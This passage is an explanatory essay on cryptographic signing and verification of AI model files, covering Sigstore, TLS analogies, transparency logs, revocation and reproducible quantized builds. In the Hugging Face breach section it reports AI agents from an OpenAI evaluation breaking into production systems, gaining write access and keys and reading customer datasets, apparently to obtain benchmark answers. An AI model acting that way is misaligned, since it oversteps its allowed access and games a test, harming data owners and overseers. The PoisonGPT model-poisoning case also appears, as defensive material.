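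In the command that Maruseac and colleagues give for checking certificates, the hospital specifies a root certificate but no particular signer. It seems that a model from an intern's side project would pass as easily as an official release, provided that both signers had suitable certificates from the same authority. Red Hat says the authority can also be a public one, in which case the hospital might accept models signed by strangers. An authority that issues certificates only to the people who release models seems much safer.

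With Sigstore, the publisher has no long-term key. A member of the release team logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the login service issues a short-lived token. The signing tool creates a new key pair and sends the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which returns a certificate that ties the new public key to that account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The tool signs the manifest, discards the private key and records the event in Sigstore's public log. The hospital can still check the signature years later because the log entry shows that it was made before the certificate expired.

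The thief then has to steal the account. In 2021, an attacker got into the account of the maintainer of ua-parser-js, a software package with over 7 million downloads a week, and published malicious versions (McCann, 2026, *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*). Someone who took over a lab's signing account could do the same with a model, and every signature would be valid. Sigstore tells signers to watch the log so they can find such signatures, but a hospital may load the model before anyone at the lab looks.

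An automated job can also sign. Its identity is then usually the location of a script in the lab's code repository. Anyone who can edit that script on the branch named in the identity can probably sign as the lab. The hospital also relies on the login service, because a service that issued false tokens could let an outsider sign as any of its users.

Signing also slightly reduces the signer's privacy, because the log is public and includes their identity. NVIDIA therefore advises people not to sign with a personal email address.

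### One check from start to finish

Suppose the hospital has downloaded a folder called discharge-model, along with model.sig, from a hub. It copied two facts from the lab's own website months ago. The lab signs its models as releases@example-lab.org, and it logs in through Google. Someone in the IT department saves Google's login address, which the documentation lists, as PROVIDER and runs:

```
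model_signing verify discharge-model \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "releases@example-lab.org" \
  --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

In outline, the tool then does the following:

1. It reads the bundle and checks, from Sigstore's trust root, that Sigstore's authority issued the certificate.
2. It compares the account and login service in the certificate with those in the command.
3. It checks the proof that the public log contains this signature, and that the signature dates from the certificate's lifetime.
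4. It uses the public key in the certificate to validate the signature on the statement.
5. It hashes the files in the folder and compares the results with the manifest.

If every check passes, the tool reports success, and the hospital knows that someone with control of the lab's account signed these files. If the lab signed with a bare key, the hospital gives the command the public key file instead of the account and login service, and the tool has no login certificate to check.

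In a demonstration with Granite 3.2, a two-billion-parameter model from IBM, Red Hat signs the model, checks it, deletes config.json and runs the same check again. The tool then reports "Signature mismatch". The message is a little misleading, because the signature was unchanged and still valid for the original manifest, but the folder no longer matched that manifest. Staff who see it should look for a missing or incomplete file before they suspect a forgery.

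### The same check without a network

Some hospitals will run the model on a server with no internet connection. They can still use a Sigstore signature, because the bundle includes the proof from the public log and the tool doesn't need to query the log itself. Somebody has to carry these things across:

| Item | Where to get it |
|---|---|
| The complete model folder | The hub |
| model.sig | The hub |
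| The model-signing package, the eight packages it requires and whatever those require | A public package index |
| Python 3.9 or later, if the server lacks it | The Python project or the operating system's supplier |
| A trust configuration file with Sigstore's root keys | Sigstore |
| The expected account and login service | The publisher, by a route separate from the hub |

The hospital gives the tool the trust configuration through the --trust_config option. The option is meant for organisations that run a private copy of Sigstore, but Sigstore also publishes an example file for its public service. The hospital would be sensible to try the whole procedure on a test machine with the network switched off. If the publisher signed with a bare key, its public key replaces the last two items, or the root certificate does if the publisher used a certificate authority.

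The root keys go out of date. GitHub, the code-hosting company, describes how this affects its own offline checks, which also use Sigstore bundles. Its trust file has no expiry date, so signatures made before the file was created continue to pass. Newer signatures pass until Sigstore replaces its keys, which typically happens a few times a year. An offline machine also can't detect whether anyone has revoked a key since the file was created. GitHub therefore recommends getting a new trust file each time people bring in newly signed material.

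That advice works well for hospitals because they have to carry new model files across anyway. The greater danger is that a model stays on the server for two years after the publisher discovers a theft. Someone in IT still needs to read the publisher's security notices on a connected machine.

Someone checking a signature with a bare key can avoid using public logs. NVIDIA's tool allows this only if the user adds an option with "insecure" in its name, because the signature then has no trusted date.

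### Why the hospital has to name the signer

The signing tool has default settings for hashing and signing, but none for verification because, according to Sigstore, "there are no sensible defaults that can be used". The tool has no way to determine whose model the hospital meant to download.

Suppose an attacker alters discharge-model, opens a free Google account and signs the result. Sigstore's authority issues a genuine certificate, and the public log records the event. The signature is valid and all the hashes match. Only the second step of the check fails, because the account isn't releases@example-lab.org.

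An engineer could easily remove that protection. Suppose the engineer writes a script to check the hospital's dozens of models. To save typing, they have the script read the account name from each model.sig and pass it to the tool as the expected identity. Every altered model signed by a stranger will then pass. The same thing happens with bare keys if the script takes the public key from the download.

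The login service matters as well as the account name. A certificate for releases@example-lab.org means that a login service confirmed that the signer controlled that address, and services may differ in how carefully they check. If the lab always uses Google, the hospital has no reason to accept a certificate for the same address that relies on another service.

Organisations that run a private copy of Sigstore can make a related mistake by not naming the signer. NVIDIA's tool adds a private trust root to the public one instead of replacing it, so without a named signer it still accepts signatures from the public service. The tool lets users describe the signer with a pattern, which is convenient for automated jobs whose names change with each release. A loose pattern could undo the protection, since one that accepts any name containing "example-lab" would also accept "example-lab-models",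 which anyone might register.

### Whether a published hash would be enough

One could fairly object that all this is more complicated than necessary, since the developer could post the model's hash on its website and users could compare it with the hash of their download. Mistral, a French AI company, has released models through magnet links, which are used on file-sharing networks and already contain a hash.

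This can work well for a single release if the hash covers every file and nobody has broken into the website. It has one advantage over a signature in that there is no private key to steal.

Signatures become more useful as the number of releases grows. If a hospital uses six models that are each updated four times a year, it needs 24 trustworthy hashes a year. With signatures, it needs at most six keys or account names, which it needs to get only once. After that, it can download the models and signatures from any hub or mirror, or copy them from a colleague's memory stick.

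A signature is also better evidence later. The developer can edit its website after an accident, and the hospital may then struggle to show which hash was there in March. Keeping a signed manifest avoids this problem. I think a carefully obtained hash is enough for roughly one or two models that rarely change, and signatures are worthwhile beyond that.

### Lookalike and reused names

Naming the signer works only if the hospital has the right name. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French start-up, altered an open model from the research group EleutherAI so that it would output that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Mithril uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h", and called the demonstration PoisonGPT.

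Google argued later that year that signatures make such attacks detectable, because the altered model will either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. This holds for a user who expects EleutherAI's signature. But a user who has misread the publisher's name may rely on the fake page to learn who the signer should be, and the check will then pass. The signature also may not identify the attacker, because it leads only to an account, which the attacker may have just opened under a false name.

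A correctly spelled name can also get a new owner. In 2025 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks showed that after someone deleted a Hugging Face account, another person could register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. They did this with names that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services still used, and the services deployed the researchers' files. A hospital that checked the model's signature with the original publisher's public key would have caught the change, because the new owner of the name doesn't have the private key.

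Login-based signatures are more exposed to this problem because the identity is a name. If example-lab.org closes and its domain expires, whoever buys the domain could recreate the releases@ address and perhaps open a new account with it. Code repositories have the same weakness. GitHub warns that its offline check compares only the names recorded at signing and can't detect that a different repository now uses the name. Its certificates also contain a repository number, which stays the same after a rename and differs for a new repository that takes the old name. GitHub tells users to compare that number when the bundle comes from elsewhere. The model-signing commands in Sigstore's documentation compare only the account and the login service, so a hospital would have to check the number separately.

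McCann also points out that a publisher's signature doesn't show which hub or registry distributed a file. Suppose the hospital keeps its own models on an internal server, and a stranger uploads a model with the same name but a higher version number to a public hub. A program that searches both may choose the stranger's. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan used this trick with ordinary software packages against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations.

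McCann proposes that every registry add its own signature and that users specify which registry may supply which names. This would help organisations that accept models from many publishers. A hospital that already requires a particular signer would reject a stranger's model even without this change. The proposal doesn't cover lookalike names, so it wouldn't have stopped PoisonGPT.

### Valid signatures on compromised releases

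SolarWinds, a US company, sells software for managing computer networks. In 2020 attackers who had got into its build system added a backdoor to one of its programs during compilation. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out as a normal update, which up to 18,000 customers installed. Their signature checks correctly passed, because the update did come from SolarWinds.

The backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, reached users in signed releases in 2024. The attacker had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust and had become a maintainer himself. Unlike SolarWinds, he knew what he was signing. A user who checked the signatures could not have told either compromised release from an honest one.

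For models, the equivalent is an intruder who changes the weights before the lab signs them. Maruseac and colleagues want labs to sign models during training and everyone to check the signature at each later use, including when someone builds another model from the signed one. Signing during training gives an intruder less time to swap the files. If a lab instead copies the weights to a shared disk and signs them a week later, anyone with access to the disk has a week to change them. Signing early doesn't help if the intruder controls the training job.

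The signature becomes useful once somebody discovers the problem, because the lab can then publish the root hash of the bad release and each hospital can check in seconds whether it has that release.

### The breach at Hugging Face

A signature should be most useful when someone breaks into the hub, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a good test of this. The intruders were agents from an OpenAI evaluation. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered the production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

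In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the apps that users host there). It made a stronger claim about its container images and published packages, which it called "verified clean". It didn't explain in the notice how it had checked either group. In the wider investigation, it said, AI agents analysed a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the intruders did and which credentials they touched. Outside forensic specialists were also helping with the investigation.

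Hugging Face published a longer report on 27 July. According to Dubach's summary, the intruders had obtained write permissions, but the company found no unauthorised code change, container image or package that had shipped, and no writes to its database from the machines it examined. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports a firmer conclusion from the company, that customers' models, datasets, Spaces and packages were not affected. The intruders did read five customer datasets, apparently related to the benchmark they were trying to solve.

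The hosted models were therefore very probably unaltered. The intruders seem to have wanted answers to a test, and changing other people's models wouldn't have provided them. But this conclusion rests on the company's own logs and the parts of its systems it examined. Comparing the hosted files with hashes stored out of the intruders' reach would have given stronger evidence, but neither the notice nor Dubach's summary describes such a comparison.

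A hospital whose model has a publisher's signature can verify the signature again to confirm whether its copy is the one the publisher signed. If the model is unsigned, the hospital can compare a fresh download with a copy or list of hashes it saved before 11 July, as long as the publisher hasn't released an update since.

Sigstore has suggested that hubs could sign unsigned models when users upload them. This would help against later tampering on mirrors, but much less against a breach of the hub, because an intruder who obtained the hub's signing credentials could sign altered files too. According to Dubach, the intruders in July reached a store of 136 keys. Publishers who want their signatures to remain trustworthy after such a breach should sign before uploading, with a key or account that the hub doesn't control.

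## How far the comparison with TLS certificates holds

Browsers use TLS, the protocol behind https web addresses, to check a signature every time somebody opens a secure website. People who want certificates for AI models often cite it as the system to copy. The hospital has already relied on TLS once, when it copied the name releases@example-lab.org from the lab's website. TLS stopped anyone on the network from showing the hospital a different name.

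### How a browser checks a website

To open example-lab.org, the browser needs a chain of certificates that leads back to one it already has:

```
root certificate           (came with the browser)
    |  its key signed
intermediate certificate   (the server sends it)
    |  its key signed
site certificate           (the server sends it; it contains
    |                       "example-lab.org" and a public key)
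    |  pairs with
private key                (stays on the server)
```

The root can't come from the server, because an attacker's server would send the attacker's own root. Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, therefore assumes that browsers get their roots by a separate route. The browser then makes four checks:

1. It uses the root's public key to validate the signature on the intermediate certificate, and the intermediate's public key to validate the signature on the site certificate.
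2. It checks that today falls between the start and end dates of each certificate.
3. It compares the name in the site certificate with the name in the address bar.
4. It makes the server prove that it holds the private key.

*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) requires the first two checks for every certificate below the root, plus a check that the authority hasn't revoked the certificate (withdrawn it early).

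The fourth check is necessary because site certificates are public and any visitor can copy one. The server has to sign a hash of all the messages exchanged so far, including random data the browser has just generated. A signature recorded from an earlier connection covers different random data, so it fails. If the check passes, someone who holds the private key is at the other end of the connection now.

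The TLS standard leaves the third check, that the certificate belongs to the intended site, to the program using TLS. A program that skips this check will accept a valid certificate for any site, which is the same mistake as checking a model's signature without specifying the expected signer.

Even browsers don't all apply the same rules. Lin, McLoughlin and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Practical, End-to-End Formally Verified X.509 Certificate Validators with Verdict* that most certificate checkers deliberately depart from the standards, often for security or to keep older sites working, which has led to a long series of vulnerabilities. They wrote out the rules of Chrome, Firefox and OpenSSL in formal logic and built a checker that is mathematically proven to follow them. It gave the same results as the originals on more than ten million certificates. Model signing has mostly avoided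 the problem of inconsistent rules so far, probably because nearly everyone uses one library.

Here is each step beside its nearest equivalent for a model:

| Step | Website | Model file |
|---|---|---|
| Trust root | More than a hundred roots come with the browser | The hospital gets the publisher's key or root itself, or uses Sigstore's root |
| Chain | Root, intermediate, site certificate | Root and signer's certificate, sometimes with an intermediate; none for a bare key |
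| Name | Address bar against certificate | Signer the hospital expects against certificate |
| Dates | Today must fall within them | The time of signing must fall within them |
| Live proof | The server signs fresh data | None |
| Contents | Encryption protects data until the connection closes | Signed hashes cover the files for as long as anyone keeps them |

Models have the advantage in the last row. The hospital can keep model.sig and check it again next year, whereas a TLS connection leaves the user with nothing to show an auditor afterwards.

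### What carries over

Anyone with the right root can run either check without contacting the certificate's issuer. Revocation used to be a partial exception on the web, because browsers could ask a certificate authority whether a certificate had been revoked. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its service for answering these queries in 2025 and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead.

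The main limitation of TLS certificates also applies to model verification. A certificate for example-lab.org shows only that whoever requested it controlled that domain at the time. A criminal who registers examp1e-lab.org, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, can get a free certificate for it within minutes, and browsers correctly accept it. The security company PhishLabs found in late 2020 that more than 80% of phishing sites used https. Models such as PoisonGPT, which was published under a lookalike name, raise the same problem.

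In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants knew exactly what the browser padlock meant, and Chrome replaced the icon two years later. Users will probably also misunderstand a green tick next to signed models on a hub, so "signed by releases@example-lab.org" would be a better label.

### Nobody allocates model names

Domain registries ensure that each domain name has one holder. A certificate authority can therefore check that an applicant controls example-lab.org by asking them to put a specified file on the site or add a specified entry to the domain's DNS records.

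Model names have no equivalent of the domain name registry. If two strangers each asked for a certificate for "Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit", a certificate authority would have no way to check which of them was entitled to the name. Account names on a hub are unique only on that hub. Model signers therefore identify themselves by email addresses, domains and code repositories, and a hospital checking a model has to work out which of these belongs with it. This is easy for a model from a famous lab but harder for a quantized copy from a volunteer who uses a pseudonym, because the "right" signer is then whoever the hospital has decided to trust.

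AI verification also lacks lists of trust roots. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run a root programme, which decides which certificate authorities' roots come with the company's software. These companies and the authorities belong to the CA/Browser Forum, which sets common rules. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* require independent audits covering every period in which an authority issues certificates. Each audit period can last at most a year, and a public report is due within three months of its end. A root programme can also punish an authority. In 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority, after a string of compliance failures.

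Programs for downloading and running models come with no comparable list. Sigstore's root is the closest thing, but Sigstore gives a certificate to anyone who can log in. Its root therefore helps the hospital find out who signed a model, but not decide whether to accept that signer.

Small lists of trusted signers are starting to appear. NVIDIA keeps one for a related purpose, deciding whose test results count as evidence about its recipes for setting up AI servers. The list sorts signers into the company's own systems, partners and community members, and the project's maintainers review each addition. Results from a signer who isn't on the list appear as "reported" but never count as corroboration. A group of hospitals could maintain a similar list of model publishers, which seems more realistic than a worldwide authority for model names.

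Browsers also require a certificate for any https address, whereas most programs will load an unsigned model without a warning. NVIDIA's tool for checking deployment bundles is stricter, but by default it holds each bundle only to the highest level it could reach, so that deliberately unsigned bundles still pass. An attacker who altered a signed bundle could apparently delete the signature, update the checksums to match and pass at the lower level. Users can prevent this by setting a minimum level.

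### DigiNotar

Web browsers accept a certificate for any domain name from any authority on their list, so the safety of every site depends on the least careful authority. Model signing could easily have the same weakness.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits. In the summer of 2011 an intruder got into its systems and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one on 10 July that covered every address ending in google.com. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and did not tell the public about the intrusion.

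In August somebody used that certificate to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. All four browser checks passed. The chain led to DigiNotar's root, the dates and the name were right, and the interceptor could supply the live proof because they held the matching private key.

The attack came to light because Chrome had a short built-in list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites. DigiNotar wasn't on it, so a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in late August and asked about it on a help forum. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar's root, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September.

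Chrome's extra rule, called pinning, is roughly what the hospital does when it stores one publisher's key and accepts no other. A hospital with a stored key is better protected in this respect than an ordinary website visitor, but it loses this advantage if it trusts any of a hundred authorities to confirm a publisher's name.

### Certificate Transparency

Pinning works for a company that makes its own browser, but browser makers couldn't maintain a list for every site. Google engineers instead proposed Certificate Transparency, which they published as a standard in 2013. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a draft to several public logs. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it, normally within 24 hours, and the authority includes these promises in the finished certificate. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since 2018.

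If DigiNotar's intruder had logged the false Google certificate under this system, Google would have seen it within about a day. If he had left it out of the logs, Chrome would have rejected it. Either outcome would have been much better than the seven weeks the certificate went undetected. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, though, and they help only if somebody reads them.

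A case from 2025 illustrates the second problem. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. The network company Cloudflare, which uses that address for one of its services, hadn't asked for any of them. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. The certificates were in the public logs the whole time, and Cloudflare runs an alert service for such entries, but it learned of them from outsiders in September 2025. Cloudflare admitted that its alerts hadn't covered this kind of certificate properly. It found no sign that anybody had misused the certificates.

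The damage would have been limited in any case, because Chrome, Firefox and Apple did not accept Fina's root, although Microsoft did. The web's "common list" of trusted roots is several lists that mostly overlap.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A log's operator could add an entry to satisfy a user and quietly remove it later. Merkle trees, which combine many hashes into one root, make this detectable. The tree is built from log entries instead of pieces of a file, and the operator regularly signs the latest root.

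An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree behind a particular root. Suppose a log has 2^30 entries, or about 1.07 billion. The verifier works up the tree from its own entry, as it would from one piece of a file, and needs one neighbouring hash at each level. Every level halves the number of values, so it takes 30 steps:

30 neighbouring hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

If the final value equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. Downloading the hashes of all the entries instead would take about 34 GB. Doubling the size of the log would add only one hash to the proof, for a total of 992 bytes.

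A consistency proof compares two roots from different times and shows that the operator has only added entries in between. Take a log that grows from three entries to four, where H again means "hash of":

```
old root = H(H12 + H3)
new root = H(H12 + H(H3 + H4))
```

A monitor that saved the old root asks the operator for H12, H3 and H4, and computes both roots from them. If the operator has secretly replaced the first entry since then, the new tree contains a different value in place of H12. If the operator sends the new value, the old root comes out wrong, and if it sends the original value, the new root does. For a log of a billion entries, such a proof needs at most 31 hashes, or under a kilobyte.

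These proofs don't stop a dishonest operator from keeping two separate trees, one with the false entry to show the hospital and one without it to show the lab. Each tree would grow correctly and pass every check. To catch this, people have to compare roots. One method is to have independent witnesses sign a root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one they saw. If the hospital demands several witnesses' signatures, the operator can't easily show it a private version of the log.

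### Rekor, and who reads it

Sigstore's public log, Rekor, is meant to prevent anyone from producing a signature and then hiding it, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*. When the hospital checks a model with a Sigstore signature, the tool uses the inclusion proof in model.sig to compute a root and compares it with a root that Rekor signed.

Sigstore has been moving to a second version of Rekor, which serves the log as fixed files that are cheap to store and copy. At launch, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* said that witnesses would become part of the log itself "soon". Until they do, the hospital has to trust Sigstore not to run two versions of the log, or rely on monitors that compare the copies of the log they receive.

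The log is useful to the hospital mainly because the lab can watch it. A thief who signs a backdoored model with the lab's account has to create a log entry, because the tool rejects the signature without one. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out that a compromised release usually leaves other traces, such as build records, but that an intruder can hide these and they may go unnoticed for a long time. Nobody can remove the log entry unnoticed, and a monitor that looks for the lab's name will find it soon after it appears.

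The lab then has to recognise the entry as false by comparing it with its own list of releases. The hospital could watch for the lab's name just as easily, but it can't do the monitoring alone because only the lab knows whether an unexpected entry is a theft or a bug fix.

Monitoring is voluntary, but a free program called rekor-monitor searches the log and works with its new version. Private search tools have become harder to write because the new version has no search index, though Sigstore plans a separate search service. Sigstore will also periodically start a new log at a different web address and close the previous one, so monitors will have to switch addresses.

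Large labs can manage all this, but a volunteer who converts models at weekends may not, and a lab that has closed won't. A hospital that uses models from such publishers gets much less from the log, although it can still use an entry as evidence after somebody discovers a theft by other means. Signatures made with a bare key needn't appear in any log, so a thief with the key can sign a model for one particular hospital and leave no public trace.

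### Signatures that outlive their certificates

A web certificate has to be valid at the moment of the visit. Its maximum life is shrinking, under a decision that the CA/Browser Forum took in April 2025:

| Certificate issued | Maximum validity |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

PKI Solutions' *CAB Forum Certificate Validity Updates 2025* (2025) lists these steps, and the 200-day limit is now in force. Certificate authorities voted 25 to 0 for the change, with five abstentions, and all four browser makers who voted supported it. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate records facts that were true on the day of issue and become less reliable afterwards. For example, a domain may have a new owner while the previous owner's certificate is still valid.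 The ballot will also reduce the period in which an authority may reuse a domain-control check to 10 days.

TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, abstained. It called the step from 100 to 47 days too drastic in a statement that Helme reproduces in *shorter certificates are coming*. It argued that phishing does far more visible harm and that nobody can show users how much risk a 100-day certificate carries. It also feared that sites unable to automate their renewals would go back to unencrypted connections. TWCA is right about phishing, but shorter certificates were never meant to stop it. It is harder to judge whether the step to 47 days is worth the trouble for small sites.

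For a model, none of these periods is long enough. If the hospital keeps a model for three years, a 47-day certificate is valid for about 4% of that time, and a Sigstore certificate lasts ten minutes. The expiry date therefore has to limit when someone may sign, not how long others may rely on the signature. Signed desktop programs are a closer comparison than websites, since Windows has long accepted a program's signature after the certificate expires if a trusted timestamp shows when the signature was made.

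To get a trusted timestamp, the signer sends a hash of the finished signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and returns the result. Suppose a certificate is valid from 10:00 to 10:10 on 3 March 2026 and the timestamp is 10:02. In 2029 the hospital can still confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. The authority never sees the model and doesn't need to know what it is.

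In the first version of Rekor, the log supplied the time itself, but the new version relies on a separate timestamp authority, and signers may choose one other than Sigstore's. The hospital therefore has to trust another party. A dishonest timestamp authority would not be enough to backdate a Sigstore signature, because an attacker would also need the private key for an old certificate, and the signing tool discards those keys within minutes. If a lab instead keeps one key for two years, someone who steals it and can also get false timestamps could backdate a model to any day in those two years.

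Signatures that last for years also lose a benefit of expiry. A website must show that it still controls its domain name each time it renews its certificate. Nobody repeats that check for a model signed in 2026, and the lab behind the name may have changed hands since.

### Revocation

If someone steals a website's private key, the certificate authority has to revoke the certificate, in some cases within 24 hours. The revocation then has to reach browsers. The CA/Browser Forum writes in the ballot that revocation services are slow and unreliable at internet scale, and that authorities don't always revoke certificates on time even when they know exactly which ones are affected. Its main solution is to shorten certificate lifetimes, because a stolen key stops being useful when the certificate expires, whether or not anyone has revoked it.

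That doesn't help someone with a downloaded model. The hospital wants to accept signatures from expired certificates, so it has to know which of those certificates an authority revoked and from what date. Suppose a thief takes a lab's key on 10 March, the lab discovers this on 2 May, and every signature has a trusted timestamp:

| Model | Date signed | If the revocation has the date 2 May | If it has the date 10 March |
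|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's first release | 5 February | Accepted | Accepted |
| Thief's altered copy | 20 March | Accepted | Rejected |
| Lab's second release | 14 April | Accepted | Rejected |

The earlier date is safer, although the lab then has to sign its second release again with a new key. The CA/Browser Forum's rules for the web also recommend moving the revocation date back when an authority learns that the theft happened earlier. The hospital's tool must then compare that date with each model's timestamp. A tool that checks only whether the certificate is on the revocation list would reject all three models, and one that ignores the list would accept all three.

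The web's rule for removing entries from revocation lists would also cause trouble if a lab copied it. An authority should delete a certificate from its list after the certificate has expired and has appeared on one more regular list. This works for browsers because they reject expired certificates anyway. But a hospital that checks the thief's copy two years later would find an empty list and accept the model. A lab that runs its own certificate authority should keep revocation entries for as long as anyone might use its models, which probably means permanently.

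Sigstore's certificates last ten minutes, so they have usually expired before anyone could revoke them. After an account theft, each hospital therefore depends on the lab to tell it which models are false. Model loaders don't include a standard channel for such notices, so they may reach the hospital by email, on a web page or not at all. This is probably the difference from the web that would do the most harm in an incident.

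### Changing keys

A website can change its keys at any time without visitors noticing, because the next certificate contains the new public key and still chains to the same root. A model publisher with its own certificate authority can do the same.

With a bare key, the publisher has to get the new public key to everyone who stored the old one. It can sign the new key with the old one, so the hospital can check the change without further help. This works for a routine change but not after a theft, because the thief can sign a "new key" of his own in the same way. The hospital would then have to go back to the lab's website, where it again relies on TLS.

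When Sigstore changes its own keys, its tools fetch the new ones through The Update Framework, where holders of the existing keys sign each new set. Old keys stay on the list with their dates of use, so old signatures still pass verification.

Sigstore warns that an older verification tool may not be able to check a signature from a newer signing tool, so verifiers should upgrade before signers. A hospital whose server hasn't been updated since 2024 may find that a new model fails verification even though nothing is wrong with it. Its staff should try a current version of the tool before they suspect an attack.

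### Quantum computers

Nearly all of today's signatures depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them using Shor's algorithm, and so compute a private key from the public one. No quantum computer that large is publicly known. NIST published its first standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024, and a draft plan from later that year would end US government use of the older methods after 2035.

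For websites, the live proof limits the danger. An attacker who gets such a machine in 2036 can impersonate sites from then on but can't go back and impersonate one in 2026. (Recorded traffic is another matter, because the attacker might be able to decrypt it, but that depends on how the two sides agreed on an encryption key and not on signatures.)

Model files have no such protection, since someone may still want to check a 2026 signature in 2036. By then an attacker with a quantum computer could compute the lab's private key and sign an altered model. The attacker could also compute the timestamp authority's key and backdate the signature to 2026. It would be harder to fool anyone who had kept an old root of the log with a fake version, because the log's tree consists only of hashes, and quantum computers are not expected to break SHA-256.

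The hospital can protect itself by checking the signature today and storing the model's root hash somewhere safe. In 2036, it can compare the files with that hash and ignore the signature. An archive that needs evidence for outsiders can instead get a new, quantum-resistant timestamp on the old signature before there are quantum computers that can forge such signatures.

New signatures are larger, which is a nuisance mainly for websites. In ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of NIST's main standard, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312, compared with about 64 bytes each for a common current method. A typical connection involves five signatures and two public keys, counting the certificates, the live proof and two log promises:

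5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

The current method needs about 450 bytes for the same job, and the server has to send this at the start of most new connections. For a 16 GB model, a few extra kilobytes in model.sig make no difference, so model publishers could switch much more easily than websites if their tools supported quantum-resistant signatures. Sigstore, for example, requires one of three elliptic-curve key types for signing with a hardware device, according to its documentation, and Shor's algorithm would break all three. A publisher who wants its signatures to remain secure in the 2040s could meanwhile sign each manifest twice, once with the standard tool and once with a quantum-resistant one.

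## Checking a converted model by rebuilding it

Suppose the lab releases discharge-model with eight billion weights at 16 bits each, or 16 GB, and the hospital wants to run it on a workstation with less memory. The hospital would probably use llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. llama.cpp requires models in the GGUF file format, and volunteers upload GGUF copies of many popular models to Hugging Face. A copy quantized to roughly four bits per weight is about 5 GB.

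The lab's signature doesn't cover the 4-bit copy. The lab's manifest lists the hashes of the 16-bit files, and nobody can compute the 4-bit file's hash from those.

The volunteer's own signature would show who made the copy, but not whether they converted the weights honestly. To check that, somebody has to convert the weights again and compare the result with the volunteer's file.

### How Debian rebuilds software

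Programmers have the same problem with compiled software. People can read a program's source code, but users install a binary file compiled from it. An intruder on the build machine can add something that isn't in the source, as happened at SolarWinds. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An outsider can then compile the program and compare hashes. *Lila* (2026), a paper on monitoring such builds, credits members of Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, with launching the Reproducible Builds project in 2015.

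Two builds of the same source often differ even when nobody has tampered with either. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) lists several causes, including timestamps, the path of the build folder, the order in which the disk lists files, and embedded randomness. Developers can remove most of these differences, for example by making every tool write the same date, and they record the ones they can't remove. Debian records them in .buildinfo files, which Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, likens to a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program.

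This has worked well. In October 2025, Reproducible Builds listed 96.3% of source packages (36,285 of 37,679) as reproducible for forky, the next Debian release, on ordinary PC processors. The project tests each package by building it twice under deliberately different conditions. A separate service monitors the packages that Linux distributions actually publish and tries to rebuild them (Reproducible Builds, February 2026 report). Users can look up the results for their own machines with a small tool that van Baal-Ilić announced for Debian in 2025.

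Debian has since made reproducibility a condition of release. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, wrote that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Since 9 May 2026, its software has blocked new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing packages that are no longer reproducible, though developers can ask for exceptions. The requirement applies to Debian 14, code-named forky, according to Rudra (2026) in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*.

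A program can be reproducible and still be hard for an outsider to check. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* therefore calls a file "verifiable" if an outsider who starts with only the published file can find out enough about its source and build environment to make an equivalent copy. For quantized models, verifiability is harder to achieve than reproducibility.

### From 16 bits to four

In a 4-bit format, the program replaces each weight with a whole number from 0 to 15, called a code. Each small block of weights shares a scale, and the program multiplies the code by the scale to get back an approximate weight. Many formats also store a minimum for each block, which this example leaves out. For a weight of 0.0132 and a scale of 0.0025, the nearest code is 5, which gives 0.0125. With a scale of 0.0026, the nearest code is still 5, but it gives 0.0130, which is closer. The second scale may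 be worse for other weights in the block, so the program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error.

Some errors harm the model more than others. Whoever converts the model can run the original over sample text and save a calibration file with statistics on how much each weight matters. The conversion program then gives priority to preserving the important weights. llama.cpp's documentation calls this file an imatrix, short for importance matrix, and recommends it for reducing the loss of accuracy.

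The whole conversion looks like this:

```
lab's signed 16-bit files
        |
        |  step 1: change of format
        v
16-bit GGUF file ----- run over sample text -----> calibration file
        |                                                 |
        |  step 2: quantization  <------------------------+
        v
4-bit GGUF file
```

An outsider who wants to rebuild the 4-bit file therefore needs more than the lab's weights.

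### What 198 popular repositories disclosed

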